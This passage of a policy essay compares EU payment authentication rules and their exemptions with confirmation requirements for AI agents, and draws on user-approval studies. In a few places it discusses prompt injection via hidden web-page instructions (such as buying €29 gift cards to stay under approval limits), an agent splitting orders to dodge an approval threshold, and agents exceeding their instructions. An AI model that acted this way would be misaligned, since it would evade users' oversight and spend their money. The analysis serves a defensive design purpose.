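|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted Action, short description | 1 in 2 | 45% | 8% |
| Permitted Action, facts organised by consequence | 1 in 2 | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Akesson and colleagues, ordinary app | 1 in 3 | 78% | 43% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, display only | 1 in 5 | 12% | Not given |
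| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 14% | Not given |

Stop rates were lowest where harmful requests were rarest. The tasks and incentives also differed, so rarity may not be the cause. Still, a real user might see one harmful request in several hundred, which is a good reason not to expect stop rates of 60% or 78% in daily use.

Checking finished work seems to be no easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers supervise an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the tests provided, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed little. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with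 AI agents made no difference.

### Which remedies work

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer with limited attention and concludes that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose 100 harmful actions come up late in long sessions. Users who have already answered more than 50 prompts would stop about five. If software approved the routine actions itself and flagged 80 of the 100 harmful ones, users who had seen few prompts would stop about 14 of the 80, which is a small improvement.

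In short sessions, asking less often may not improve how well people check. Yan also tested a version in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the user. The stop rate was 53.9%, slightly lower than with 18 prompts. Similarly, showing warnings only on risky payments did not significantly reduce fraud in the British experiment, although people completed 8 percentage points more of their genuine payments. Asking less often mainly seems to save time and reduce false refusals, except where people are already tired of prompts.

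**An easy way out.** The most effective change in the British experiment was to add prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment:

| Version of the app | Stop rate | Genuine payments not made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 43% |
| With cancel and postpone buttons | 90% | 57% |
| With the buttons, and warnings only on risky payments | 96% | 50% |

The combined version still worked when the fraud came third, with only 1% of participants paying. The buttons made people less willing to pay anyone, but the last column overstates the harm because a customer who postpones a genuine payment can still make it later. An agent's prompt could likewise offer "not now" as prominently as "approve".

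The postpone button lets people wait but doesn't force them to. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't show that a compulsory wait would help, because fixing a defect also takes time, and a user could spend the wait looking at something else.

Many login systems now show a number on the login screen that the user must enter on their phone. If a thief is logging in, the number appears on the thief's screen, so the user has nothing to type. Some German banks go further and have customers re-enter part of the payment details on a separate card reader, which calculates the approval code from them. A payment altered by malicious software then fails even if the customer doesn't notice the change. However, a typing error also blocks the payment.

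Having the user type the answer is the best of these designs because it does not depend on vigilance. But the user has to know the right answer independently, so it does not help against a false invoice. For an agent's purchase, a user could type their maximum price before seeing the order. No equivalent exists for a database script. Companies also find typing inconvenient. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would stop asking people who log in and confirm on the same device to type the number, and ask them only for a yes or no.

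When Alhanahnah and Chadwick's device read the payment details aloud as well as showing them, the share of people who noticed that the details had changed rose from 12% to 33%. This was a large improvement, but two-thirds still missed the change. The experiment included only five payments, so it can't show whether people would stop paying attention to the voice as they got used to it.

After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of this. A visible failure had a much briefer effect. Programmers fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

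If a second reviewer checks independently and either reviewer can refuse, the combined stop rate is 1 − (1 − s)², where s is each reviewer's own stop rate. Two people who each stop 60% would together stop 84%, but the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would rise to only about 25%. The false refusal rate would rise in the same way, from 5.9% to about 11% in Yan's case.

Real reviewers are rarely independent, since both see the same screen and may miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the software missed 116 dangerous commands and the human testers caught six of those, which raised the stop rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the software and the testers had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The AI Act's two-person check on face matches could easily have the same problem, because two officials comparing the same blurred photograph will tend to agree.

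In Anthropic's earlier tests, the software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether a weak check is still worth having

Defenders of confirmation can reply that even an unreliable check deters wrongdoing and leaves a record. Deterrence can't prevent an agent's honest mistakes, but it could discourage someone from planting malicious instructions on a web page. If 20 users' agents read the page and each user has a 14% chance of refusing the resulting action, the chance that at least one refuses is about 95%. A weak check can therefore expose an attack that targets many people, as long as the refusal reaches someone who investigates it. A prompt with a button for reporting a suspicious request would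 be more useful for this than one that only lets the user cancel.

The record of who approved an action is a weaker benefit of requiring confirmation. Software can log an agent's actions without asking anyone, so the approval adds only the name of the person who pressed the button. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A record of such approvals could therefore mislead an investigator.

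A record would be more useful if it included tests. Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt, so nothing dangerous could run no matter what the tester pressed. A company could occasionally test its own staff this way, and a law could require it to report the stop rate and false refusal rate instead of the number of approvals. People who know about such tests might also read more carefully, as participants in the payment experiment did after hearing that some requests might be false.

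## Exemptions from confirmation and how they are used

People check requests less carefully once they have answered many of them, so a confirmation law has good reason to exempt some actions. The legislator then has to decide which actions can be exempt and who decides whether to use an exemption in each case. SCA has a list of exemptions that companies have used for billions of payments. Some merchants have also found ways around the check that nobody intended as exemptions.

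### Small payments and business systems

The European Commission's technical standards exempt several kinds of payment because they are small, low-risk or hard to interrupt:

| Exemption | Largest payment | Limit on repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless payments in shops | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Low-value remote payments | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| Fares and parking at unattended machines | None | None |
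| Secure corporate payment systems | None | None, but regulators must be satisfied with the system's security |

Other exemptions cover trusted payees and regular payments of the same amount. The limits on repeated use prevent a thief with a stolen card from making €50 contactless payments all day. These limits restart each time the customer authenticates.

The EBA has confirmed that only one of the two limits applies, either the total amount or the number of payments. If a bank counts payments, a thief could spend €250 in five taps before needing a PIN. If it adds up amounts, the thief could spend only €150, but could do so in 150 payments of €1. Applying both limits would be stricter and hardly more complicated.

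According to the EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption*, a plastic card and its digital copy on a phone have separate counts, even when they draw on the same account. A customer who carries both can therefore spend twice the limit without authenticating. The person who asked the EBA about this had a good argument for separate counts. If the count were shared, a customer who authenticated on their phone would also restart the count for a stolen card, even if they had not yet noticed the theft.

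For the corporate exemption, the regulator assesses a whole payment system rather than each payment. The EBA and ECB report that it was the most common exemption for remote credit transfers in 2024, with a fraud rate of only about 0.0001%. However, thieves have little to gain from these systems anyway. A company that runs an AI agent inside a closed accounting system could reasonably ask for similar treatment.

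### Transaction risk analysis

Transaction risk analysis (TRA) lets a provider skip SCA for remote payments it judges low-risk. Both the payment and the provider have to qualify.

For each payment, the provider's software calculates a risk score in real time, using the customer's past spending and the locations of the payer and payee, among other things. The provider cannot use the exemption if the software detects unusual spending, an unusual device, malware, a known fraud pattern or a suspicious location.

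The provider must also have a low fraud rate, which Article 19 of the technical standards defines roughly as:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments

The provider calculates this over 90 days, separately for cards and credit transfers. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The lower the rate, the larger the payments the provider may exempt, as the European Commission's limits show:

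| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose an acquirer handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €550,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.055%, so it qualifies for exemptions on payments up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate becomes 0.07% and the limit drops to €100. The acquirer then signs up a supermarket chain with €200 million of online sales and no fraud. Its rate falls to about 0.058% (€700,000 out of €1.2 billion) and the limit returns to €250, although the amount of fraud is still €700,000.

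A provider must tell its regulator as soon as its fraud rate exceeds a limit, but it has to stop using the exemption for that range of payments only after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It can start again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has given the regulator evidence of the lower rate. An auditor must check the provider's method and fraud rates every year. The European Commission requires an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that.

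Another weakness of the formula is that it combines exempt payments with those that went through SCA. Suppose €800 million of the acquirer's payments go through SCA, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and the other €200 million are exempt, with a rate of 0.195%. Together they contain €550,000 of fraud, so the overall rate is again 0.055%. The acquirer qualifies for the €250 limit even though the fraud rate on its exempt payments is more than three times the 0.06% allowed. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator could discover this, but only the combined rate determines whether a provider keeps TRA.

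### How much companies use exemptions

Transaction risk analysis (TRA) covered about 29% of remote card payments made without strong customer authentication (SCA) in 2024, more than any other exemption, according to the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Merchant-initiated transactions made up 22%. Providers reported another 26% as outside the rule's scope for other reasons, a label the two authorities say needs investigation.

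TRA was much rarer for credit transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that banks are being cautious, but the stricter fraud limits and the €500 maximum probably matter too, since many transfers are larger than that.

These are the fraud rates for remote card payments without SCA:

| Reason for not applying SCA | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TRA | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
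| Merchant-initiated | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Reported as outside the rule | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Payments exempted under TRA had about the same fraud rate as remote card payments overall, which was 0.091%. The EBA and ECB compare the TRA rates with the 0.033% for all card payments, which makes TRA look more than twice as risky as normal, but the 0.033% includes payments in shops, where the fraud rate is only 0.007%. An average rate is still slightly disappointing, because providers are supposed to choose the safest payments for TRA, and the average includes purchases from foreign sites, which have far more fraud.

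French banks seem better at choosing which payments to exempt. For online card payments within France in 2025, the OSMP reports a fraud rate of 0.03% for payments exempted through 3-D Secure, half the rate for those with SCA. The 0.03% covers all exemptions, not only TRA. The rate is probably low partly because the issuer can refuse an exemption requested through 3-D Secure and ask the customer to authenticate instead.

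AI laws could copy this arrangement. The company that operates an agent could ask to skip confirmation, while the user's bank or email provider, which knows more about what the user normally does, could insist on it.

### Choosing the most generous provider

The TRA exemption depends on the acquirer's fraud rate, not the merchant's. A merchant with several acquirers can therefore send a €400 order to whichever one qualifies for the €500 limit. This is legal, and Forter's *PSD2* (2026) recommends it. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, also describes a clothing retailer that raised its exemption rate from 2.5% to 93% of eligible payments. Forter chose this success story, so it is weak evidence about typical merchants, but it does show that some merchants actively manage exemptions to avoid losing sales.

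The practice is not necessarily harmful. Acquirers have a reason to be selective, because accepting too many risky orders raises their own fraud rates and may lose them the exemption. Before the rule took effect, Fedorova reported in *SCA rules threaten existing PSP-merchant relationships* that payment companies were already reassessing merchants on their fraud rates.

An agent's operator would also have an incentive to use whichever shopping or payment service asked for the fewest confirmations. This would be acceptable if services lost their exemption when their results were bad, but much more worrying if they could obtain it just by describing themselves as low-risk.

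### Relabelling

Some merchants avoid SCA by describing a payment as something the rule does not cover. The OSMP's *Mesures de prévention de la fraude sur les paiements par carte* (2024) states that merchants sometimes process ordinary online purchases as telephone orders, or send them outside 3-D Secure, to avoid the duty to authenticate. The OSMP does not say how common this is.

The 26% of payments that providers reported as outside the rule is weaker evidence, because it includes real exceptions, such as purchases from shops whose payment company is outside the EEA, and perhaps telephone orders that providers reported in the wrong place. Ordinary online card purchases fall under the rule, since the EBA has explained that the customer initiates the payment. The share of payments reported as outside the rule fell from 31% in early 2022 to 25% in late 2024.

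Treating risky payments as outside the rule could also help a provider keep its exemption for transaction risk analysis. The fraud rate in Article 19 covers payments made with strong customer authentication or under an exemption, so these payments would apparently not count.

France responded by limiting how much a customer can spend without SCA in payments made outside 3-D Secure. The limit applies to the total spent with one card at one merchant over 24 hours. It started at €500 in June 2024, fell in steps to €1.01 by May 2025 and has been €0.01 since January 2026. If a purchase exceeds the limit, the issuer refuses it, where possible in a way that lets the merchant try again with SCA. Properly authorised merchant-initiated payments are exempt. A merchant can apply for a waiver if its fraud rate is below 0.13% or the limit causes more than 20% of its payments to fail, but it must also show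 what it is doing about fraud.

The fraud rate for French online payments with neither 3-D Secure nor SCA fell from 0.18% in 2024 to 0.13% in 2025. Telephone and postal orders, which have a separate limit of €500, fell by 21%, after falling by only 6% the year before. The OSMP thinks customers probably switched to other ways of paying, such as online card payments and transfers. If so, many of them did not need to give their card details over the phone.

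#### Labels in AI laws

AI laws give companies many opportunities to relabel their systems. The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The developer decides whether its system qualifies and must document the reasons. The exemption could fairly cover a program that converts CVs to a common format, but not one that also ranks the candidates, because the Act always treats systems that profile people as high-risk. The developer of the ranking program might still describe it in much the same way as the simpler one.

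Article 6(3) is more like the "outside scope" label than like TRA. A company can use the TRA exemption only while its measured fraud stays low, whereas a developer can rely on Article 6(3) without measuring any harm. A regulator can ask for the developer's assessment and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. Those duties don't apply until December 2027, so abuse of the exception is only suspected so far.

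The GDPR's rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing" creates a similar incentive. A lender could have an employee approve every recommendation its software makes and then argue that the decisions are not solely automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

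There is evidence from New York City, although its law requires audits rather than confirmation. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year and publish a summary. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying solely on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its tool is not covered because a manager also considers other factors.

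Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had published an audit and 13 the required notice to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs, but nobody outside a company can tell which.

Payment companies have to report the payments they consider outside the rule, which is how the authorities discovered there were so many. An AI law could require companies to report how many actions they treat as outside the confirmation duty, and why. This would not stop companies from relabelling actions as outside the duty, but a regulator would at least know where to look.

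### Splitting

Any exemption for small amounts gives people a reason to split a large payment into several small ones, although a merchant would usually find it awkward to charge a customer many times for one purchase. The running totals in the technical standards and in the French plan guard against splitting, but there is little published evidence of how often it happens.

An AI agent could do this much more easily. Suppose an office manager requires approval for purchases over €100 and asks an agent to buy ten chairs at €90 each. A single €900 order would need approval, but ten orders of one chair each would not. The agent might split the order without trying to evade the rule, for instance because the large order was stuck waiting for approval. Anthropic's models have already worked around obstacles in a similar way to finish a task.

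A running total would help. If the agent could spend no more than €200 between approvals, it could buy two chairs for €180 but would have to ask before buying the third. How the law defined the total would be very important:

- **Across shops.** The French limit applies to one merchant at a time. An agent under a similar limit of €100 could buy one chair from each of ten shops.
- **Across agents.** If each agent had its own count, like a card and a phone, a user with three agents could spend three times the limit. One agent could also start several others to share the work.
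- **After approval.** When the user approves one agent's purchase, the counts for the others should not restart. Otherwise the user could unknowingly give a compromised agent more money to spend.

The best arrangement is probably to limit the total payments a user's agents can make without confirmation, with a smaller limit for each agent. Someone would have to combine information from different shops and agent companies to apply the overall limit, and the user's bank is better placed to do this than any one of them.

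For actions without a price, limits on what an agent can do unconfirmed must count the items or people affected, such as files deleted or email recipients. An agent can delete 10,000 files with one command or send one email to 5,000 people, so a limit of five commands or five emails would provide little protection.

### Rerouting abroad

A merchant could also avoid SCA by using an acquirer outside the EEA. The OSMP found that payments through these acquirers make up only about 1% of online payments with French cards but 12% of the fraud, with a fraud rate of almost 2%. This is strong evidence that these payments are risky, but not evidence that merchants moved abroad to avoid SCA, since the same figures could come from foreign shops that have always had foreign acquirers.

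In October 2025, France began to extend its spending limits to these payments, region by region. For acquirers in the Americas and Asia, the limit started at €2,000 in March 2026 and fell to €500 in September. French authorities can't give orders to an American acquirer, but French issuers can refuse its payments.

The AI Act already has a wider reach than SCA because it covers foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce. An agent company therefore could not avoid the law simply by moving its servers. Enforcing the law against a company with no European office would still be difficult. A more practical approach, as in France, would be for the company that holds the user's account to reject actions that arrive without a confirmation.

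### Attacks aimed at exempt payments

There is only weak evidence that criminals target payments likely to be exempt. The EBA and ECB suspect that they do, because most kinds of exempt remote card payment have more fraud than card payments in general. But when compared only with other remote card payments, low-value payments had just slightly more fraud than average in 2024, and payments exempted under transaction risk analysis (TRA) had no more than average. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, well over the €30 limit for the low-value exemption.

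Fixed limits are easy to exploit because anyone can look them up. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page could tell AI agents to buy a €29 gift card, knowing that a purchase over €30 would need approval. Transaction risk analysis (TRA) is harder to plan around because the attacker does not know how the bank will score a particular payment.

An AI law could make fixed limits less predictable by requiring confirmation for a random sample of exempt actions. If 5% of small purchases required confirmation and an attacker needed to make 20 of them, the user would have about a 64% chance of receiving at least one request, but would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

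### Exemptions that depend on results

TRA's best feature is that companies must keep qualifying for it. A similar rule for AI agents could let an operator skip confirmation for purchases up to €100 as long as users reversed or successfully disputed no more than 0.1% of them. Operators would then have a reason to make their agents more reliable, and users of the most reliable agents would see fewer prompts.

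Harm would be much harder to measure, however. Bank customers usually notice missing money and complain, but a user may not find out for months that an agent deleted the wrong file or told a client the wrong date. An operator could then have a good record mainly because nobody had checked for errors.

Operators could also dilute their harm rates with harmless actions more easily than acquirers can dilute their fraud rates with safe payments. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, a rate of 0.1%. If the operator adds 400,000 calendar look-ups, the rate falls to 0.02%. An acquirer has to win a supermarket's business to get the same effect, but an operator can have its agent look at a calendar with almost no effort. A legislator should therefore require a separate rate for each kind of action and include only actions taken without confirmation. Excluding confirmed actions would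 also prevent the problem in Article 19, where payments with SCA can hide fraud in exempt ones.

The test would be less reliable for small operators because they make fewer exempt purchases. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 in a quarter and its agent's true error rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. The agent would still have about a 40% chance of making at most one error, and the operator would then pass. The law could require a minimum number of actions before an operator qualifies, but this would favour large companies.

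Past results are also less informative about agents than about payments. An acquirer's merchants and customers change gradually, but an operator can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to how the new one performs. Operators should probably have to qualify for the exemption again with each major new version. If errors rise sharply, a regulator should be able to suspend the exemption within days, since the two quarters that payment companies get would be far too long.

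Even a long and honest record would not justify exempting every kind of action. The transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption covers payments only up to €500, so a bank knows the most it can lose by wrongly exempting a payment. But an AI agent that has managed a company's database without error for a year could still delete it the next day. Exemptions based on results are best suited to actions that are easy to reverse or can cause only limited damage.

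## Permission given once for many later actions

A standing permission lets the customer approve a class of later payments in advance, whereas an exemption lets the payment company decide to skip SCA. European payment law has three kinds of standing permission, and they are the closest parallel in payments to letting an AI agent act for a month without asking.

### The three arrangements

| Arrangement | What the customer approves at the start | What may vary later | How the customer ends it |
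|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee list | The payee | The amount and the date | Removes the payee from the bank's list |
| Recurring payments | The payee and a fixed amount | The date | Cancels the series |
| Merchant-initiated transactions | An agreement with the merchant | The amount and the date, within the agreement | Withdraws the permission |

With a trusted payee, the customer still starts every payment. A tenant who has listed their landlord as one can send €900 or €9,000 without SCA, unless the bank requires it. With a recurring payment, such as a gym fee of €30 a month, the customer has to authenticate again if the amount rises to €35. An electricity company that takes merchant-initiated payments can charge €70 in July and €140 in January without any action by the customer.

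Under PSD2, a customer can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. Withdrawing consent stops the payments but does not end the underlying contract, so a gym, for example, may still demand its fee.

The compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation (PSR), in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would add a similar arrangement for credit transfers of varying amounts. The customer would authenticate once, when setting up the arrangement, and the payee would then request each transfer. The agreement between them would have to state how often the payee can request money, how much, and in what circumstances the amount can change. By contrast, the text's definition of a merchant-initiated transaction includes no maximum amount or end date.

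### Fraud under each arrangement

Merchant-initiated transactions made up 22% of remote card payments without SCA in 2024, so standing permissions are common. These are the fraud rates that the EBA and ECB report:

| | Remote cards, late 2024 | Credit transfers, late 2024 | Remote e-money, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | 0.02% | 0.004% | 0.023% |
| Recurring payments | 0.13% | Below 0.0005% | 0.074% |
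| Merchant-initiated | 0.12% | Does not apply | 0.049% |

For comparison, the average fraud rate in 2024 was 0.091% for remote card payments, 0.001% for credit transfers and 0.018% for e-money.

Narrower permissions are not always safer. Recurring payments fix both the payee and the amount, but they have the lowest fraud rate of the three only on credit transfers, not on cards or e-money. Trusted payees have the lowest rate on cards and the highest on credit transfers.

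The difference probably depends on who chooses the payee. In credit transfer fraud, a scammer often persuades the customer to send money. If the scammer also persuades the customer to add the scammer's account to the trusted list, later payments of any size can go through without SCA. A fixed payment of €50 a month is much less useful to a scammer who wants €4,000 today. A thief with stolen card details can use the trusted list to avoid SCA only at shops that the real customer chose.

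Recurring card payments also multiply the effect of a mistake made at the start. If a thief opens a €10 monthly subscription with a stolen card and the cardholder notices after six months, one failed check has allowed six fraudulent payments, compared with one for a single purchase.

The 0.12% may partly measure fraud in ordinary purchases that merchants have labelled as merchant-initiated. The recitals of the PSR text describe the notion of a merchant-initiated transaction as "subject to abusive reliance" by companies that want to avoid SCA.

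The rates also change too much for the terms of the permission to explain them. Fraud on card payments to trusted payees fell from 0.19% in late 2022 to 0.02% two years later, although the exemption stayed the same. The rate for recurring card payments was 0.13% in both periods.

A larger gap is that fraud statistics leave out most of what people dislike about standing permissions. They exclude forgotten gym memberships and price rises that the customer agreed to in the small print, because neither is fraud. They would also exclude an AI agent spending its budget on the wrong things, so they are better evidence about theft than about overly broad permissions.

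### Whether an agent's purchase can be merchant-initiated

If an AI agent's purchases counted as merchant-initiated, the user could authenticate once and the agent could then shop without further SCA. PSD2 does not define the term, but the PSR does. The definition is in Article 3(56) of the April text and Article 3(67) of the version the Council adopted in October. It has three main conditions:

- The payer has given the payee a mandate to place payment orders.
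- The mandate rests on an agreement between the two of them for products or services.
- The payee can start a payment without the payer first doing something specific to trigger it.

A separate article on SCA, numbered 85 in April and 91 in October, removes the authentication requirement only if the payee initiates the payment "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". AI agents do not appear in the definitions or the articles on SCA, where "agents" are businesses, such as those that provide services for a payment company.

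*An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a purchase the customer asked for is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). If a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the customer has triggered the payment. An MIT also requires the customer to give the shop a mandate, and here the customer has authorised only the agent.

The second point matters more for agents that work independently. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy coffee from any shop whenever the house runs low. The user does nothing specific before each purchase, so a company could argue that nobody has triggered the purchase. But the user still has no agreement allowing the shop to take money.

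A company could also argue that the PSR text does not require SCA for an order that software places while the user is asleep. The text defines a payment transaction to include orders placed "by the payer, or on his behalf", but requires SCA where "the payer" places an order. The argument is weak because the text also applies SCA to payment initiation services, which place orders at a customer's request. The exception from SCA covers payments initiated by the payee, and an agent working for the buyer is not the payee.

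#### Opposing views

Some companies and commentators want one authentication to cover an agent's later purchases. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, recommends merchant-initiated transactions with "explicit, agent-scoped consent" for card payments. The newsletter Open Banker suggests that a single SCA check could link an agent to a verified user, who would not have to repeat the check for each payment.

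Reply's approach could work if the user also gave each shop a mandate, but consent that names only the agent would not meet the definition. The PSR could have clarified what Open Banker describes, but its articles on SCA do not. They require SCA when a customer remotely creates a digital copy of a card, which might cover giving an agent its own card credentials, but they do not extend that first check to the agent's later purchases.

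Lawyers seem to agree that strong customer authentication (SCA) is a poor fit for AI agents. Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* predicts new consent rules because SCA is "not well suited to autonomous agents" that make many purchases. In March 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* described the EU's agent payment schemes as pilots, so the issue had affected few real customers by then.

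Official bodies have so far raised this question but not answered it. In February 2026 the payment company Stripe told a forum of European financial supervisors that shopping agents may raise issues of SCA, fraud and liability, according to the forum's minutes (EFIF, 2026). The *Rapport annuel de l'Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026) includes the security of shopping through AI agents in the OSMP's work programme for 2026 and 2027.

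Berryman's reading is more convincing, but a merchant might not wait for a ruling. The 3-D Secure protocol lets a merchant label a request made without the customer as "Other payment". Berryman notes that the label records only what the sender calls the payment, which is not the legal test.

#### What this means for independent agents

A shop's own agent can meet the rule much more easily. If a supermarket offered an agent that restocks a customer's kitchen, the customer would give the mandate directly to the supermarket. An independent agent that compares ten supermarkets would need ten such mandates, or a fresh authentication for each purchase. The rule therefore favours agents run by the shops they buy from, and those shops have a reason to make their agents choose expensive products.

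An independent agent could also use the ordinary exemptions. If the user has put a supermarket on their trusted list, the bank may skip SCA whether the user or an agent placed the order. But that exemption has no maximum amount, so a user who wanted to let an agent spend €150 at one shop would have to rely on a permission that also covers €1,500.

The EBA could fix this without a new law. Under the PSR, it must draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force, and it may base exemptions on the amount of a payment and how often it recurs. It could exempt purchases that stay within a limit the customer has authenticated, as long as the bank checks the limit each time.

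### What a spending mandate limits

Spending mandates for agents, such as those in AP2, are already narrower than most merchant-initiated arrangements. Suppose a user lets an agent buy household goods from one online shop, for up to €150 a month, for 30 days:

| What goes wrong | Effect of the mandate |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to order from a fake shop | Blocks the order |
| The agent tries to buy a €900 television | Blocks the order |
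| Hidden instructions make the agent buy gift cards for a thief | Limits the loss to €150 |
| The agent buys the wrong size or a poor product | Limits the loss to €150 |
| The agent buys food that someone in the house is allergic to | Limits the price but not the harm |
| The agent accepts a free trial that later costs €20 a month | May not limit the later charges |

The free trial is a difficult case because the first order costs nothing and the shop takes the later payments under its own agreement with the user. Those payments could continue after the agent's 30 days end. The PSR text offers some protection, since the user would have to authenticate if the shop's mandate were set up remotely with the payment company involved.

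Even the spending limits depend on how the software applies them. If the mandate begins on 20 March and the software counts calendar months, the agent can spend €150 in March and another €150 in April, which is €300 within 30 days. If the "one shop" is a marketplace with thousands of sellers, the agent can still buy from nearly all of them.

A limit for each user also does little to reduce the total loss from an attack on many users at once. If hidden instructions on a popular product page reach 10,000 agents with the same mandate, an attacker could take up to €1.5 million, even though no user loses more than €150.

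Broad instructions are harder to limit. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order, so the purchase orders set the limit. A false invoice that quotes a real order number and the right amount would still match, so the company also needs a list of approved bank accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions a request to "book a good hotel in New York", which sets no price and could lead to a far more expensive booking than the user expected.

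Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require the permission to be limited in scope but leaves most of the detail to agencies. The Federal Trade Commission would write standard terms for delegation, which could define "a month" and "one shop" so that each agent company does not choose its own definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American technical standards, would identify or develop protocols for granting and withdrawing consent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, so a shop might not know whether an order outside the mandate is a valid contract.

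Time limits do little to prevent damage that happens all at once. An agent with permission to tidy a user's inbox for 30 days could delete every message on the first day. An expiry date protects the user from harm that builds up slowly, such as a monthly charge, but a mandate over files or emails also needs a daily limit on what the agent can do.

### Changing and withdrawing a mandate

Withdrawal works only if it reaches whoever can stop the next action. A bank holds its customer's list of trusted payees, so removing a payee from that list is enough. But the agent company, the shop and the payment company may each have a copy of an agent's mandate. Suppose the user in the example cancels on day 10, after the agent has spent €60. If the shop checks only the signature and the expiry date, a compromised agent could still spend the other €90 during the next 20 days. The bank or card issuer is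 the best place to record a withdrawal, because it can refuse the payment even if the agent company does nothing.

Reducing a permission should also be easier than extending it. The PSR text would require SCA when a customer raises a spending limit, which is sensible because a thief would also want to raise it. The current technical standards require SCA for any change to the trusted list, apparently including removals. A customer who has lost their phone may urgently need to remove a payee but be unable to authenticate. An AI law could require a fresh check only for a higher limit, a new shop or a later expiry date.

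EU law already requires renewal for one kind of standing permission, the kind customers give to account information services. These apps read a customer's bank data, for example to show several accounts together. Under the PSR text, their customers would have to authenticate again once 180 days have passed since the last check. A mandate to spend money could reasonably expire sooner. Users might approve renewals out of habit, but a renewal screen could give them something more concrete to judge than the original limits by listing what the agent bought in the past month.

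## Abandoned payments and switched-off confirmations

A confirmation step also stops some actions that people want. Some shoppers give up when their bank asks them to authenticate, and the shop loses a sale. Users of AI agents have an easier option, because they can often switch off the prompts and keep using the agent.

### What counts as a lost payment

An online purchase can fail in at least five ways:

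- the customer sees the challenge and leaves;
- the customer tries to authenticate but fails, for instance by entering an old code;
- something breaks, such as a text message that never arrives;
- the issuer refuses the payment, perhaps for lack of funds;
- the customer leaves the basket before trying to pay.

Only the first three are drawbacks of the confirmation step, and only when the customer is genuine, because the rule is meant to make thieves fail the challenge.

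Visa's *Minimising abandonment in Strong Customer Authentication* lists typical reasons customers abandon a payment at the authentication challenge: the bank has the wrong phone number, the phone has no signal, the screen doesn't display properly, or the process is too long. Visa blames all of these on poor design. Some customers probably also reconsider the purchase during the pause, and abandoning it is not necessarily a loss for them.

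Mixing up these measures can make the same system look good or bad. Mastercard reported that the approval rate for payments authenticated through 3-D Secure never fell below 94% in 2021. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic money companies, cited Mastercard data from the first half of that year in which about 22% of browser payments and up to 53% of in-app payments failed at the challenge. Both can be true because the approval rate excludes customers who never finish authenticating. If 22 of 100 customers drop out and issuers approve 94% of the other 78 payments, about 73 go through.

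### Forecasts before the deadline

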